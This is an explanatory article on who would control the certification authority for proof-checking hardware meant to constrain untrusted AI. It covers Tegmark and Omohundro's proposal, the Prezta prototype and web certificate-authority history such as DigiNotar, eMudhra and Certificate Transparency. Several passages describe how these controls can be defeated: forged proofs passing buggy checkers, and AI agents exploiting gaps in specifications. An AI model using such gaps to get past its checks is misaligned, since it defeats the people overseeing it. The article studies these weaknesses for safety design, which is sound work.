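# Who controls the certification authority for proof-checking hardware

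## Devices that act only on approved proofs, and the powers their controllers hold

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed safety device, such as a DNA synthesiser, drone or AI chip, that would carry out an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a written rule, called the specification. A small program or circuit called the proof checker would test the proof. The idea appeals to some AI safety researchers because a proof can be quick to check even when it is very hard to find. People could then use the work of an AI system they do not trust, because the device would not carry out an action without a valid proof.

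A class of proof-checking devices still needs a certification authority to decide which specifications, proof checkers and updates the devices will accept, and to sign that decision so that they recognise it. The authority could permit harm by approving a bad rule, or stop every device that depends on it by withholding approval. Advocates of proof-checking hardware have written a lot about the proofs but fairly little about the authority.

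### The 2023 proposal

The idea grew out of proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. In that scheme, a program comes with a proof that it satisfies the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended the scheme to physical machines. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro runs the research organisation Beneficial AI Research.

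They call a machine of this kind provably compliant hardware. It follows a provable contract, a formal specification that secure hardware checks before an action takes place. They imagine such contracts at every step of a bioterrorist's plan, so that chips would not run uncertified AI programs and synthesisers would not make DNA without a proof of safety. Omohundro later wrote in *Regulating AGI* that the contract executes the action if and only if the proof passes the check.

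The two authors propose provable meta-contracts, which constrain how people create or change other contracts. A meta-contract might fix a voting procedure for updates or require contracts to obey local law. At the highest level, it might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy. These rules depend on decisions that a proof cannot make. Someone must decide who can vote, whose law applies to a drone that crosses a border, and how to translate that law into logic. Someone must also write the topmost meta-contract, which no other contract constrains.

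Tegmark and Omohundro say little about who would set the standards. They compare AI to medicines, which a company can sell only after satisfying government-appointed experts. For AI, the standards "would be agreed upon by society", and hardware would enforce them automatically. The comparison overlooks that a drug company can take a regulator to court and a legislature can overrule one. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to make violations physically impossible, so an objector would have to win before the device refuses to act, or else persuade whoever holds the key.

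Proof-checking schemes differ in who sets the policy. In proof-carrying code, the recipient of the program sets it and bears the risk. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a newer, cryptographic version of this arrangement, in which the consumer sets a policy and the agent supplies an action with a certificate. Tegmark and Omohundro instead call for a global industry standard, which the owner of a device could not relax.

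Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specifications, with AI help, and the proof checker, which AI may not write. They warn that small groups with too much power become targets for attack, but one of their proposed applications would concentrate power sharply. Chips would need a steady supply of expiring digital tokens, perhaps from a regulatory agency, and the issuer could shut down every dependent AI system by halting the supply. In his later essay, Omohundro suggests that organisations like NIST, the US standards institute, could write contracts for security and correctness, and he accepts that the law must accommodate such contracts. He does not address why other governments would accept contracts written by an American agency.

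### The cryptographic parts

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature uses two numbers, one secret and one public. The holder of the secret number, called the signing key, uses it to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public number can confirm that this key signed exactly that message. Signing the hash of a long program therefore serves as signing the program.

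The root key is the key a device trusts without further evidence, usually because the manufacturer put it there, and the device derives its trust in other keys from it. Revocation means telling devices to stop accepting a previously approved key, certificate or program. Revocation only works on devices that receive the message, which is one reason to put expiry dates on approvals as well. Attestation means the device sends out a signed report of the software and rules it is running.

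When a device lacks approval or cannot check it, it either stops working (fails closed) or keeps running (fails open). Failing closed means that a lapsed signature causes an outage, while failing open gives an attacker a reason to cut the connection.

### A worked example: commanding a relay

The clearest small example of such a system is *Prezta* (Wei, Borisov et al., July 2026), a prototype for the equipment that runs power grids, factories and traffic systems. These devices have little computing power and can go decades between upgrades. At many sites, a separate gateway computer decides who may send them commands. Prezta removes the gateway. Instead, the person making a request runs the access rules on their own computer and proves to the device that the rules allow the request.

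Suppose a technician wants a relay in an electrical substation to open a circuit breaker.

1. The policy authority, Prezta's counterpart of a certification authority, writes the access rules and compiles them into a program. It computes an identifier that commits it to that exact machine code, signs the identifier and sends it to the relay. Wei and colleagues advise attaching an expiry date.
2. The technician logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token stating the technician's role.
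3. The technician's laptop runs the rule program on the token, the requested operation, the time and the laptop's network address. It does so inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a compact proof that a program ran correctly. Prezta uses one from the company RISC Zero.
4. The relay receives the request and the proof. It checks the authority's signature on the identifier and the expiry date, then checks that the proof belongs to the program with that identifier.
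5. The relay compares the facts stated in the proof with what it can observe: its own clock, the sender's network address and the operation actually requested. If everything matches, the breaker opens.

The last comparison matters because a compromised laptop could produce a valid proof for yesterday's date. The proof also shows only that a particular program returned "permit" for particular inputs, which does not establish safety.

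Wei and colleagues found that, for most of the test policies, a proof took about 28 seconds to produce and about 15 milliseconds to check. They measured both times on a cloud server with 16 virtual processors, so the checking time on a relay's own chip is an extrapolation. They label the code unaudited.

For faster revocation, they suggest a server that signs a short statement confirming that a policy is still in force. The laptop passes the statement to the rule program, which checks it. The relay never receives the statement. The policy authority decides whether a program requires one and how recent it must be.

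### What the proof removes, and what it leaves

The device does not need to trust whoever produced the proof. An intruder may control the technician's laptop and still be unable to forge a permission. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) obtain the same benefit for AI agents that book travel or make payments. Each operation an agent requests must carry a proof that the operation complies with an agreed contract, and the guarantee holds whether the agent is careless or malicious.

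Proof checking still requires trust in five things, the first of which is the specification. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every step passes the check, but the trip is useless if the dates differ. An agent that optimises within the written clauses will exploit such gaps.

Proofs also depend on a model of the world, because they concern records and descriptions. If a payment service charges a fee that the ledger omits, the ledger can stay within budget while the customer does not. Wei and colleagues' security theorem assumes that the policy authority, which holds the key, is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a utility guarding its own relays, but much less so for rivals sharing a standard. The relay also needs an accurate clock, since with the wrong date it may honour an expired policy or reject a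 current one.

The fifth is the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of 300 lines, short enough for people to understand. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) examined a research checker of about five thousand lines, built for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found 13 bugs. Some steps accepted the user's stated conclusion without checking it, and the team showed that forged proofs could get arbitrary unsafe programs past the kernel. Their replacement has a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, which is a large improvement, though it still relies on the compiler and on the part of the kernel that specifies what needs proving.

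RISC Zero's system has had similar problems. In June 2025, NIST's *CVE-2025-52484 Detail* recorded that three releases of version 2.0 lacked a constraint, which a malicious prover could exploit. In August, GitHub's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the system allowed two answers for some integer divisions, one of them wrong. Prezta uses a later version, 3.0.3, so neither flaw affects it.

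Wei and colleagues note that Prezta's rules can change without new software on the device, but its proof checker cannot, and that a checker update would be critical if it fixed an error that let false proofs through. Somebody must therefore be able to replace the checker on devices already in use. Whoever can do this could also install a checker that accepts anything, so control over checker updates is a greater power than control over any single specification.

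RISC Zero's *On-Chain Verifier Upgrade and Deprecation* describes three ways to control the checkers the company runs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Developers can use a checker that nobody can alter or shut down, even after someone finds a flaw. They can add a permanent emergency stop that a designated guardian can trigger. Or they can rely on a list that an administrator maintains, with a delay before new checkers take effect so that users can object or leave. RISC Zero's *Verifier Contracts* recommends the company's own list for most applications. Anyone can also trigger the emergency stop, without an official's approval, by submitting a proof that a sound checker would reject but this one accepts. The auditing firm zkSecurity describes the same feature in RISC Zero's version for Solana, another blockchain.

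### Six powers and four failures

"Control" of a certification authority covers several powers, and different bodies could hold them.

| Power | What its holder decides | Who holds it in Prezta |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | What an action must satisfy | The policy authority |
| Signing | Which rules, checkers and updates devices accept | The policy authority for rules; nobody named for checkers |
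| Refusing to sign | Who goes without approval or renewal | The policy authority |
| Revoking | When an existing approval ends | The policy authority, or a server it appoints |
| Watching devices | Who can see what devices run and who uses them | An optional logging server |
| Replacing the authority | Whose key devices trust next | Nobody; the scheme has no step for it |

The power to refuse approval is the easiest of these to overlook, because an authority can shut machines down by doing nothing if approvals expire and devices fail closed. The power to monitor devices also deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A foreign intelligence service could use the attestation reports that reassure a safety inspector to learn how many machines a country has and what it does with them.

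These powers can go wrong in four ways. The first is harmful approval, which happens when the authority signs a specification that permits harm or when the checker has a soundness bug, meaning it accepts a false proof. The opposite error, a completeness bug, makes a valid program impossible to prove. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports seven completeness and correctness bugs across three proof systems.

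Wrongful refusal, in which a device blocks an action it ought to allow, can result from a completeness bug or from a government pressuring the signer. It can also happen without anyone being at fault. Under the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, a proof must cover every situation the model allows, so the check can reject a request that would have done no harm. An agent may also fail to find a valid proof in time.

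Anyone who steals the authority's key can issue approvals in its name, because devices cannot distinguish one keyholder from another. The last problem is an error that nobody can correct, such as a lost root key or a flawed checker built into the chip.

Safeguards that reduce one risk can increase another. An emergency stop limits harmful approvals but lets its guardian wrongfully refuse actions. A checker that nobody can change is safe from a thief with an update key, but its mistakes are permanent. Requiring k of n parties to sign makes theft harder, but it also makes urgent repairs easier to block.

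### Whether such devices exist, and what can stand in for them

As of December 2026, no manufacturer appears to sell, in large numbers, machines that require a safety proof before acting. Prezta is a prototype, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation of their framework to future work.

The closest equivalent in wide use is a kind of software called a rollup, which processes transactions away from the main Ethereum chain and reports the results back to it. L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, counted $30.94 billion secured in them on 24 October 2026. That figure includes systems that accept results unless someone challenges them, so the amount in systems that require a proof for every result is smaller. Rollups also depend on people who hold keys. *Native proof verification*, a 2026 proposal to change Ethereum, notes that every rollup maintains its own checking software, and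 that a custom group of signers or a voting organisation must approve each upgrade.

Evidence about governance therefore has to come mostly from systems in which a signature alone determines what a machine will do, such as web browsers, personal computers and phones. Institutions have run the signing infrastructure for these systems for decades, sometimes badly. The comparison is fair because proof-checking devices rely on the same infrastructure. Without the proof, the Prezta example would still have a root of trust, a signed identifier, an expiry date, a revocation service and an authority that might be careless, coerced or robbed.

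Control through proof-checking hardware is weaker in some respects than control through signed programs. Signing a program approves one object, which the signer could in principle have inspected, whereas signing a specification approves every action that anyone can ever prove satisfies it, including actions the signer never imagined. A single mistake therefore reaches further. An app store can turn away one developer, but a proof-checking device lets anyone with a valid proof act without asking. To exclude somebody, the authority has to change the rule, revoke it or write the exclusion into it. Proof checkers also give attackers a way in that needs no stolen key, which is to find a gap in the specification. The party searching for gaps may be an AI system far better at finding them than the people who wrote the specification. Few of the older systems faced that pressure when their designers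 decided who would hold the keys.

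## Website certificates: how browsers police certificate authorities

When someone opens a banking site, the browser relies on a website certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular web address. Certificate authorities (CAs), which are companies or public bodies, sign the statement after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browser makers decide which CAs to trust. A single certification authority for a class of proof-checking devices would do both jobs. On the web, disputes between CAs and browser makers are unusually well documented in public records.

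### How a browser decides to trust a site

A browser comes with a root store, a list of the root keys of the certificate authorities (CAs) it trusts. A CA keeps its root key offline and uses it to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which in turn sign certificates for websites. When a customer visits a bank's site, the bank's server sends its own certificate and the intermediate one. The browser checks the address and the dates, then follows the signatures up to a root in its store. If the signatures don't lead to one, the browser shows a full-page warning.

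The browser never checks that the bank chose this CA. Dozens of CAs have roots in the major stores, and nearly all of them can sign for any address. A site owner can publish a record naming the CAs allowed to issue for its address, but only the CAs consult that record, so it does not stop an intruder who controls one. In k-of-n terms, the web requires one signature out of n, so each additional CA is another one that attackers could target, though it also gives site owners more choice of supplier.

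### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration among notaries. It sold website certificates, ran part of the Dutch government's certificate system and issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs DigiNotar's collapse.

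The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The company kept its CA servers in a secured room on a separate part of the network, but its firewall allowed many exceptions. The intruder tunnelled through office computers, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The signing keys were stored in a tamper-resistant module, but once an employee's smartcard had activated a key, the intruder could have the module sign false certificates without stealing the key.

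Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's CA servers, which also held the logs, and had altered records on them, so nobody could show afterwards which of the company's certificates were genuine.

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that then revealed certificates missing from the company's records. They revoked the ones they found and hired an outside security firm. On 28 July they learned that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate. By the end of the month the company believed it had contained the intrusion. It did not warn the public, and it did not report the crime to the police until 5 September.

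It had missed a certificate valid for every address under google.com. From 4 August, attackers used that certificate on a large scale to pose as Google, probably by corrupting the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. People share and change network addresses, so the count only roughly indicates the number of victims. The attackers could have read victims' email and reset their passwords for other services.

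The attack came to light because the attackers impersonated Google, which had built an extra check for its own sites into Chrome. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. The Dutch government's response team heard from its German counterpart and contacted DigiNotar the next day. DigiNotar then revoked the certificate, 41 days after discovering the breach.

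On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and installed its own director at the company. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then removed it, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The state could not replace DigiNotar's government certificates immediately, so they remained in force until 28 September. The tax administration kept some certificates longer, accepting the remaining risk.

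### Removal for breaking the rules

Most of the later removals involved CAs that had repeatedly broken the rules, with no known attack on users. In 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest sellers of certificates, issued unauthorised test certificates for Google's addresses. In early 2017 a researcher found more improper test certificates. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had supervised its outside partners poorly and questioned at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called that figure exaggerated and admitted to 127. Google went ahead with the removal, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates.

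In its 2024 case against Entrust, Google cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Another CA, Sectigo, later took over Entrust's public certificate business. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) made similar complaints about Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google listed the issuer names that website operators could look for to identify affected certificates. One was Taiwan's cabinet, so an American company's decision affected certificates issued in the name of another government.

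In the Entrust case and those that followed, Chrome usually rejected only certificates issued after a cut-off date. It could do this because Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, supplies timestamps that a CA cannot easily backdate.

A security failure at eMudhra, an Indian CA, led to a dispute about conduct. On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne sent browser makers messages signed with the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificates, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). The company had generated the keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. Jackson reported in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, blocked the certificates within three hours of learning of the problem. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on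 20 October.

eMudhra then had to account for its other keys. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) summarises its answer: it had created eight more keys at the same ceremony in April 2025, and during import they had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer. eMudhra had no evidence of theft or misuse, but it could not show that it had followed its own rules. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) found its answers unconvincing and set a cut-off for its remaining root. By then eMudhra (2026) had announced that it was leaving the business.

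| CA | Grounds | Notice from Chrome | Certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder signed false certificates | None | Lost trust |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Poor supervision and improper certificates | About 7 months for older certificates, 13 for the rest | Lost trust on those dates |
| Entrust, 2024 | Years of compliance failures | Four and a half months | Kept trust until expiry |
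| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Compliance failures and unkept promises | Two months | Kept trust until expiry |
| eMudhra's weak keys, 2026 | Anyone could compute them | None | Lost trust the same day |
| eMudhra's remaining root, 2026 | No convincing account of key handling | Under four weeks | Unaffected by Chrome's cut-off |

Symantec got more time because removing it abruptly would have broken a large part of the web. Whatever an authority's size, much of the disruption falls on its customers. By 28 October eMudhra had moved about 30,800 certificates belonging to a group of American customers from the root behind its weak keys to its other hierarchy. On 10 November InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities and is probably the group eMudhra moved, announced that this hierarchy was no longer viable either. It gave institutions six days to replace their certificates.

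Users in India complained that two government sites would not load. Mozilla's public ticket for the incident, *eMudhra* (2026), links to both complaints. EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra's Weak Certificate Keys* (2026) reports that the Indian government called the disruption brief and limited, and formed a team to investigate.

### Who writes the rules

CAs and browser makers negotiate a common rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, in a voluntary body called the CA/Browser Forum. A proposal needs two-thirds of the CAs' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, so either group can block it.

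Disputes over the maximum lifetime of a certificate have tested this arrangement for years. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) would have shortened it sharply, but 24 CAs voted against and only one, the non-profit Let's Encrypt, voted in favour. The browser makers split two against two. A month later, the Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum from 39 months to 825 days as a compromise. The CAs defeated another attempt to shorten it, the Forum's *Ballot SC22* (2019), although every browser maker that voted supported it.

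In early 2020 Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla followed. The CAs had won the vote, but they could not sell certificates that Safari would refuse.

When Apple proposed a 47-day limit in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 CAs and all four browser makers voted in favour, five CAs abstained and none voted against. The CAs had changed their position partly because software for renewing certificates automatically had become common, which made short lifetimes practical, and partly because they had learned that Apple could impose a limit without them. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025), written for DigiCert, still described the question as hotly contested. SECOM of Japan, one of the CAs that abstained, supported shorter lifetimes in the long term, according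 to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

Each browser maker also runs its own root program, which admits and removes CAs and can add rules that the Forum never voted on. Chrome's policy requires that a CA's value to users outweigh the risk of keeping it. Mozilla stops trusting newer roots for websites 15 years after their creation (Mozilla, *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*). A browser can also remove a root when the CA has done nothing wrong. In July 2026, Chrome dropped three DigiCert roots because they were not used only for websites (DigiCert, *Google Chrome Root Removal*, 2026).

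A CA that breaks a rule has to publish an incident report, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can question it and browser makers will see if it doesn't answer. *Firmaprofesional* (2026), a report by the user clopez, explains a CA's breach of a rule in Chrome's program. A ticket about another CA, eMudhra, had 124 people on its notification list. One commenter asked why eMudhra had not recorded the second batch of revocations as a key compromise, since it could not prove proper handling. Four days later, eMudhra had not replied.

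Voting in the CA/Browser Forum does not protect a CA from removal. Chunghwa Telecom voted on the Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) a year after Chrome decided against the company. eMudhra voted on the same ballot and collapsed three months later.

### Revocation and the 47-day certificate

A CA can revoke a bad certificate by adding it to a signed list or by answering live queries about its status. Live queries slow page loading and reveal to the CA which sites a person visits. They also go unanswered often enough that browsers have generally accepted a certificate when no answer arrives, so an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can usually get around the check by blocking the query.

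DigiNotar's status server had a different weakness. It answered "good" for any certificate it did not recognise, as was standard practice, and gave that answer to more than 650,000 queries about the false Google certificate. Fox-IT counted the victims from the network addresses in those queries, which shows how much a CA can learn about people's browsing.

Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to users in the background, which is how they blocked eMudhra's weak keys within hours. Other programs often have no such channel. Apple fixed its Mac command-line tools only on 9 November, 23 days after the first report.

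Certificates expire without anyone having to send a message. The 2025 ballot cuts their maximum lifetime in stages, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. CAs will eventually have to confirm control of a web address within the ten days before they issue a certificate for it. Certificates will contain outdated information less often, and the web will be able to abandon a broken cryptographic method sooner.

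A 47-day limit would still have been too long to protect the Iranians whose traffic the attackers intercepted. A certificate signed on 10 July 2011 with that limit would have expired on 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked the attackers' actual certificate. Short-lived website certificates also don't help when an attacker has a CA's own key, because the attacker can keep signing new ones. eMudhra's weak certificates had been public for about 18 months before anyone raised the alarm, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

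Short certificate lifetimes also give CAs more power over websites. A site that must renew every few weeks can go offline if every CA refuses to issue it a new certificate or its owner forgets to renew.

### States that want their own roots

Russia faced that problem in 2022, when sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine led several Western CAs to stop serving Russian banks and other organisations. Some also revoked existing certificates. Russia's digital ministry responded by setting up a national root and issuing free certificates. The Russian browser Yandex accepted them, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not add the root.

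The Russian government argued that the country's websites had to keep working whatever foreign suppliers did. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered that the root would let the state impersonate any site to anyone who installed it. Both points are sound, because foreign CAs could refuse service and the root let the Russian state sign false certificates, a power it could easily abuse.

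A browser can separate those two powers by accepting a root only for certain addresses. Google limited a French government root in this way in 2013 and an Indian one in 2014, after unauthorised certificates for Google sites appeared under each. Yandex said it would accept the Russian certificates only for listed sites. This restriction is useful, but it depends on Yandex, a Russian company that the state can pressure.

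In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers in the capital to install a government root certificate so that equipment on the network could decrypt, read and re-encrypt their traffic. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the system targeted at least 37 addresses, mainly social media and Google services. The government said the certificate protected citizens from hackers and fraud. It stopped the interception after about three weeks and called it a test. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate that August. When the government tried again in 2020 with a new certificate, they and Microsoft blocked that one too.

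Chrome normally honours roots that a user or employer adds to a computer, and Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the places where it looks for them. In Kazakhstan the browser makers refused to honour a root that users had added, because they judged that the users had not added it freely. They were probably right, and their decision protected people whom Kazakh law did not. It also meant that four American organisations decided whether to honour a foreign government's instruction to its own citizens.

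The European Union has challenged that position by law. Article 45 of its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, as revised in 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates and display the owner's verified identity. National supervisors approve the CAs that issue these certificates, and browser makers may not add their own mandatory requirements.

More than 500 researchers signed a letter against the draft. They, Mozilla and other critics warned that any member state could approve a CA that helped it intercept traffic across the Union, and that browser makers would need that state's consent to remove the CA. The European Commission and European CAs replied that users deserve to know which legal entity runs a site, and that a few foreign companies should not decide alone which European CAs survive.

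The final text addresses part of the criticism. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections. A European standard also lets a site use an ordinary certificate for encryption and a linked qualified certificate for identity. Under that design, a government-approved CA could misstate who owns a site but could not use the qualified certificate to intercept its traffic.

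The law also lets a browser maker act against a qualified certificate on security grounds, provided it notifies the authorities. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate in place, the supervisor can ask the browser maker to restore recognition. The DigiNotar case gives some reason to worry about this step, because the Dutch regulator that registered the company for qualified signatures ended the registration 11 days after the government had withdrawn trust. This is only one case, but it favours letting browsers act before they have to argue their case.

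### Have the browser makers become the new authority?

A common objection to this policing is that it has moved the CAs' power to a few browser companies. The latest evidence is Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December. From 15 March 2027, Chrome intends to stop trusting any CA key of a common type called P-256. Every site that depends on one has 102 days from publication to get a new certificate, however well its CA has behaved. Google cites the urgency of moving to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. In the meantime, it recommends that CAs use keys that meet a US National Security Agency standard. That may be good engineering advice, but other governments will notice that the standard is American.

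Having several browser makers does little to limit each one's power to exclude a CA. Few businesses can tolerate a full-page warning in any major browser, so Google, Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla can each badly damage a CA, and Google or Apple could probably put it out of business. In November 2026 Chrome and Firefox kept accepting older certificates under eMudhra's remaining root, while Microsoft scheduled an end to default trust in that root. Sites that wanted to work for every visitor had to meet the strictest deadline. Having several root programs does give some protection against harmful approval, because no browser maker can force the others to trust a bad CA.

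CAs cannot appeal to an independent body. Google also runs its own CA, which competes with the ones it polices. But browser makers publish their reasons and usually give notice, and the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* describes how outside comments changed one proposed rule. None of the removals from DigiNotar to eMudhra clearly served a browser maker's commercial interests. The CAs' record was worse when they had more power than the browser makers, as the 24 votes against shorter certificate lifetimes in 2017 suggest.

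The objection is therefore right about who holds the power, but web users are probably safer for the change. Much of the reason is that browser makers can be strict, because removing a CA rarely takes its customers off the web. A site whose CA loses trust can usually get a certificate from another one the same day. The owner of a proof-checking device that accepted only one certification authority could not switch to another.

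## Public logs of what was signed

After the DigiNotar break-in, the company could not say what it had signed. The break-in prompted engineers at Google to design Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities enter their certificates in public logs run by several organisations. Anyone can read these transparency logs, and an operator who alters an old entry risks being caught. A certification authority for proof-checking devices could use the same kind of log to publish every specification, proof checker and update it signs.

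### From submission to signed promise

Suppose a CA is about to issue a certificate for a bank's website.

1. The CA signs a precertificate, a draft containing a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the entry within a set period, traditionally 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the bank.
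4. A customer's browser checks the signatures on the timestamps. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs.
5. The log operators add the entry. Monitors, who may be site owners, companies or volunteers, download new entries and search them for addresses they care about.

A CA cannot excuse a bad precertificate by saying that it never issued the final certificate. In a mailing-list discussion (Stradling and Markham, 2015), Stradling, who worked for the CA Comodo, quoted the standard's rule that wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the final certificate.

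Browsers generally check that a log operator has promised to record a certificate, but do not ask for proof that the operator kept the promise. Asking the log about each certificate would have the same drawbacks as a live revocation query. If the operator breaks the promise, the certificate contains signed evidence of it, but somebody has to compare the certificate with the log to find out.

### The hash tree

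*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, from the internet standards body IETF, specifies that each log is a hash tree. In a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. Finally, it hashes ab and cd together to get the root, a single fingerprint of the whole log. The operator signs the root along with the number of entries. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft of a newer design, calls such a description of the log's complete state a checkpoint.

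An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For C, the operator supplies only d and ab. The reader hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get a root. If that root matches the signed one, C is in the log. An operator who had left C out would need to invent values that produce the signed root, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound.

A proof for one entry in a log of four needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with n entries therefore needs about log₂ n hashes per proof, rounded up. That is about 20 hashes for a million entries and 30 for a billion, or 640 and 960 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash. One log run by Let's Encrypt closed with 144,660,325 entries, so its proofs need at most 28 hashes.

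A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log held entries A to D, and the operator has since added E and F. The operator hashes E and F to get ef, then hashes the old root with ef to get the new root. It sends the reader ef, and the reader hashes the saved root with ef and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed A in the meantime, no value of ef would produce a match. Other log sizes take a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

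Repairing a damaged tree would break these proofs. In September 2025 IPng, a network operator that runs certificate logs, retired a log about two weeks after launch because a software bug had put incorrect data into it. IPng opened a replacement, and the web was hardly affected, since CAs can use other logs. An authority whose devices accepted only one log would have to get every device to accept a new one before it could switch.

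### What the logs have caught

On 14 September 2015, a Symantec CA signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google found it in the logs, one of which DigiCert ran. Since January of that year, Chrome had required logging for extended validation certificates, a premium type that includes the owner's verified identity. The precertificate was valid for one day, and Symantec said it came from an internal test.

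Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found several more that Symantec had missed by searching the logs for a few minutes. After a second audit, Symantec reported another 164 certificates covering 76 registered domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016, and Chrome extended the rule to every CA in 2018. The improper certificates that started Symantec's final dispute with Google in early 2017 were also found through the logs.

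### The certificates nobody noticed

Fina, Croatia's state financial agency, is also a CA. Between February 2024 and August 2025, it issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, a network address belonging to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Millions of devices use the service at that address to look up websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that an attacker who had such a certificate and could intercept the traffic could have posed as the service to any program that trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but Chrome's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not.

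All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs a log and offers customers a service that warns them about unexpected certificates, but its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to network addresses. Its staff had also never turned on alerts for all the company's own domains, because they received too many alerts to review by hand and had not built good enough filters.

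Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its official channel, and the right team learned of the problem from a public mailing list on 3 September. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) also listed the certificates publicly that day and noted that three were still valid. Microsoft began blocking them that evening, and Fina revoked them the next morning, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

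Fina's staff had entered an address that was not theirs while testing their system. Perincic, writing for the agency in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, counted 13 certificates, including one for an address belonging to the software company Oracle. Fina's published policy had allowed test certificates since 2019, and yearly internal and external audits had not stopped them. Fina's own checks sampled customers' certificates but not test certificates. Volunteers belatedly found the mis-issued certificates by reading the logs.

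Cloudflare saw no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. The discovery also involved luck, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not require log timestamps and would have accepted an unlogged certificate. Perincic later acknowledged that Fina had not logged 33 valid certificates, all for payment services.

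### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees, showing only the victim the tree that contains a false certificate and showing monitors a tree that omits it. The inclusion and consistency proofs are valid within each tree, so neither the victim nor the monitors see anything wrong. To expose this deception, called a split view, somebody must compare the two signed roots.

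Independent servers called witnesses make that comparison routine. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness signs it only if it comes with a valid consistency proof. Devices reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures. The work is light because the witness does not store or read the log itself. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that a witness for a firmware log could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate.

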